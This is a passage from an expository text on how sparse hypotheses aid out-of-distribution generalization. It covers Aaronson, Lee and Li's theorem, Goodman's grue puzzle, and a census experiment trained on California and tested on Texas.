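In the XOR problem, the data contain enough information to reject x₃, but the network still favours it. Often the data don't contain enough information to choose between classifiers. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog, a classifier that swaps the two animals whenever that pixel is yellow fits the training data as well as one that ignores the pixel. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. "Grue"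 describes every emerald seen so far as accurately as "green" does.

Aaronson and colleagues propose that a learner should by default favour sparse hypotheses, which depend on few features. The "green" hypothesis depends only on the kind of stone, while the "grue" hypothesis also depends on the date. This presupposes that the world is already divided into features, which they state openly as part of the theory.

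Suppose the truth depends on at most k of n features. The main theorem concerns every rule that also uses at most k features and fits all the training examples. With enough examples, all such rules have an error of at most ε on the training distribution and on certain shifted ones. A shifted distribution qualifies if it matches the training distribution jointly on the features that the rule or the truth uses. The other features may change in any way. The number of examples grows roughly as

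(D + k·log n)/ε

where D measures how flexible the rules are on k given features. Searching among many features is cheap. For k = 2 and a million features, k·ln n is only about 28.

The matching condition excludes most of the failures in the earlier sections. The theorem gives no guarantee for a rule that uses a spurious feature whose relation to the core feature changes. Choosing a sparse rule can even mean choosing the wrong feature. In the first worked example, the best single-feature rule uses the spurious feature, and its accuracy falls from 97.7% in training to 2.3% after reversal.

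XOR is a more favourable case. A single exception rules out x₃, while −x₁x₂ fits every example using only two features, so a learner that searched all two-feature rules would find it with little data. The ReLU network trained by SGD does not behave like that learner. Aaronson and colleagues leave open which practical algorithms would find sparse rules. A penalty on squared weights does not favour such rules, because it tends to spread weight over correlated features.

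Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. A rotation can turn a rule that uses one feature into one that uses all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on k directions instead of k coordinates. For these rules, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to n rather than log n.

Their experiment used census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, training on California and testing on Texas. They fitted logistic regression to 711 columns with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of the weights to zero. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

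| Columns used, on average | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models score almost the same in California, but in Texas the densest scores more than 9 points below the best. Choosing by held-out California data would have picked the model in the third row, which scores only about half a point below the best in Texas. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, so the number of columns may not be the only cause of the drop. Part of the shift comes from the encoding, because columns for categories found only in California are always zero in Texas.
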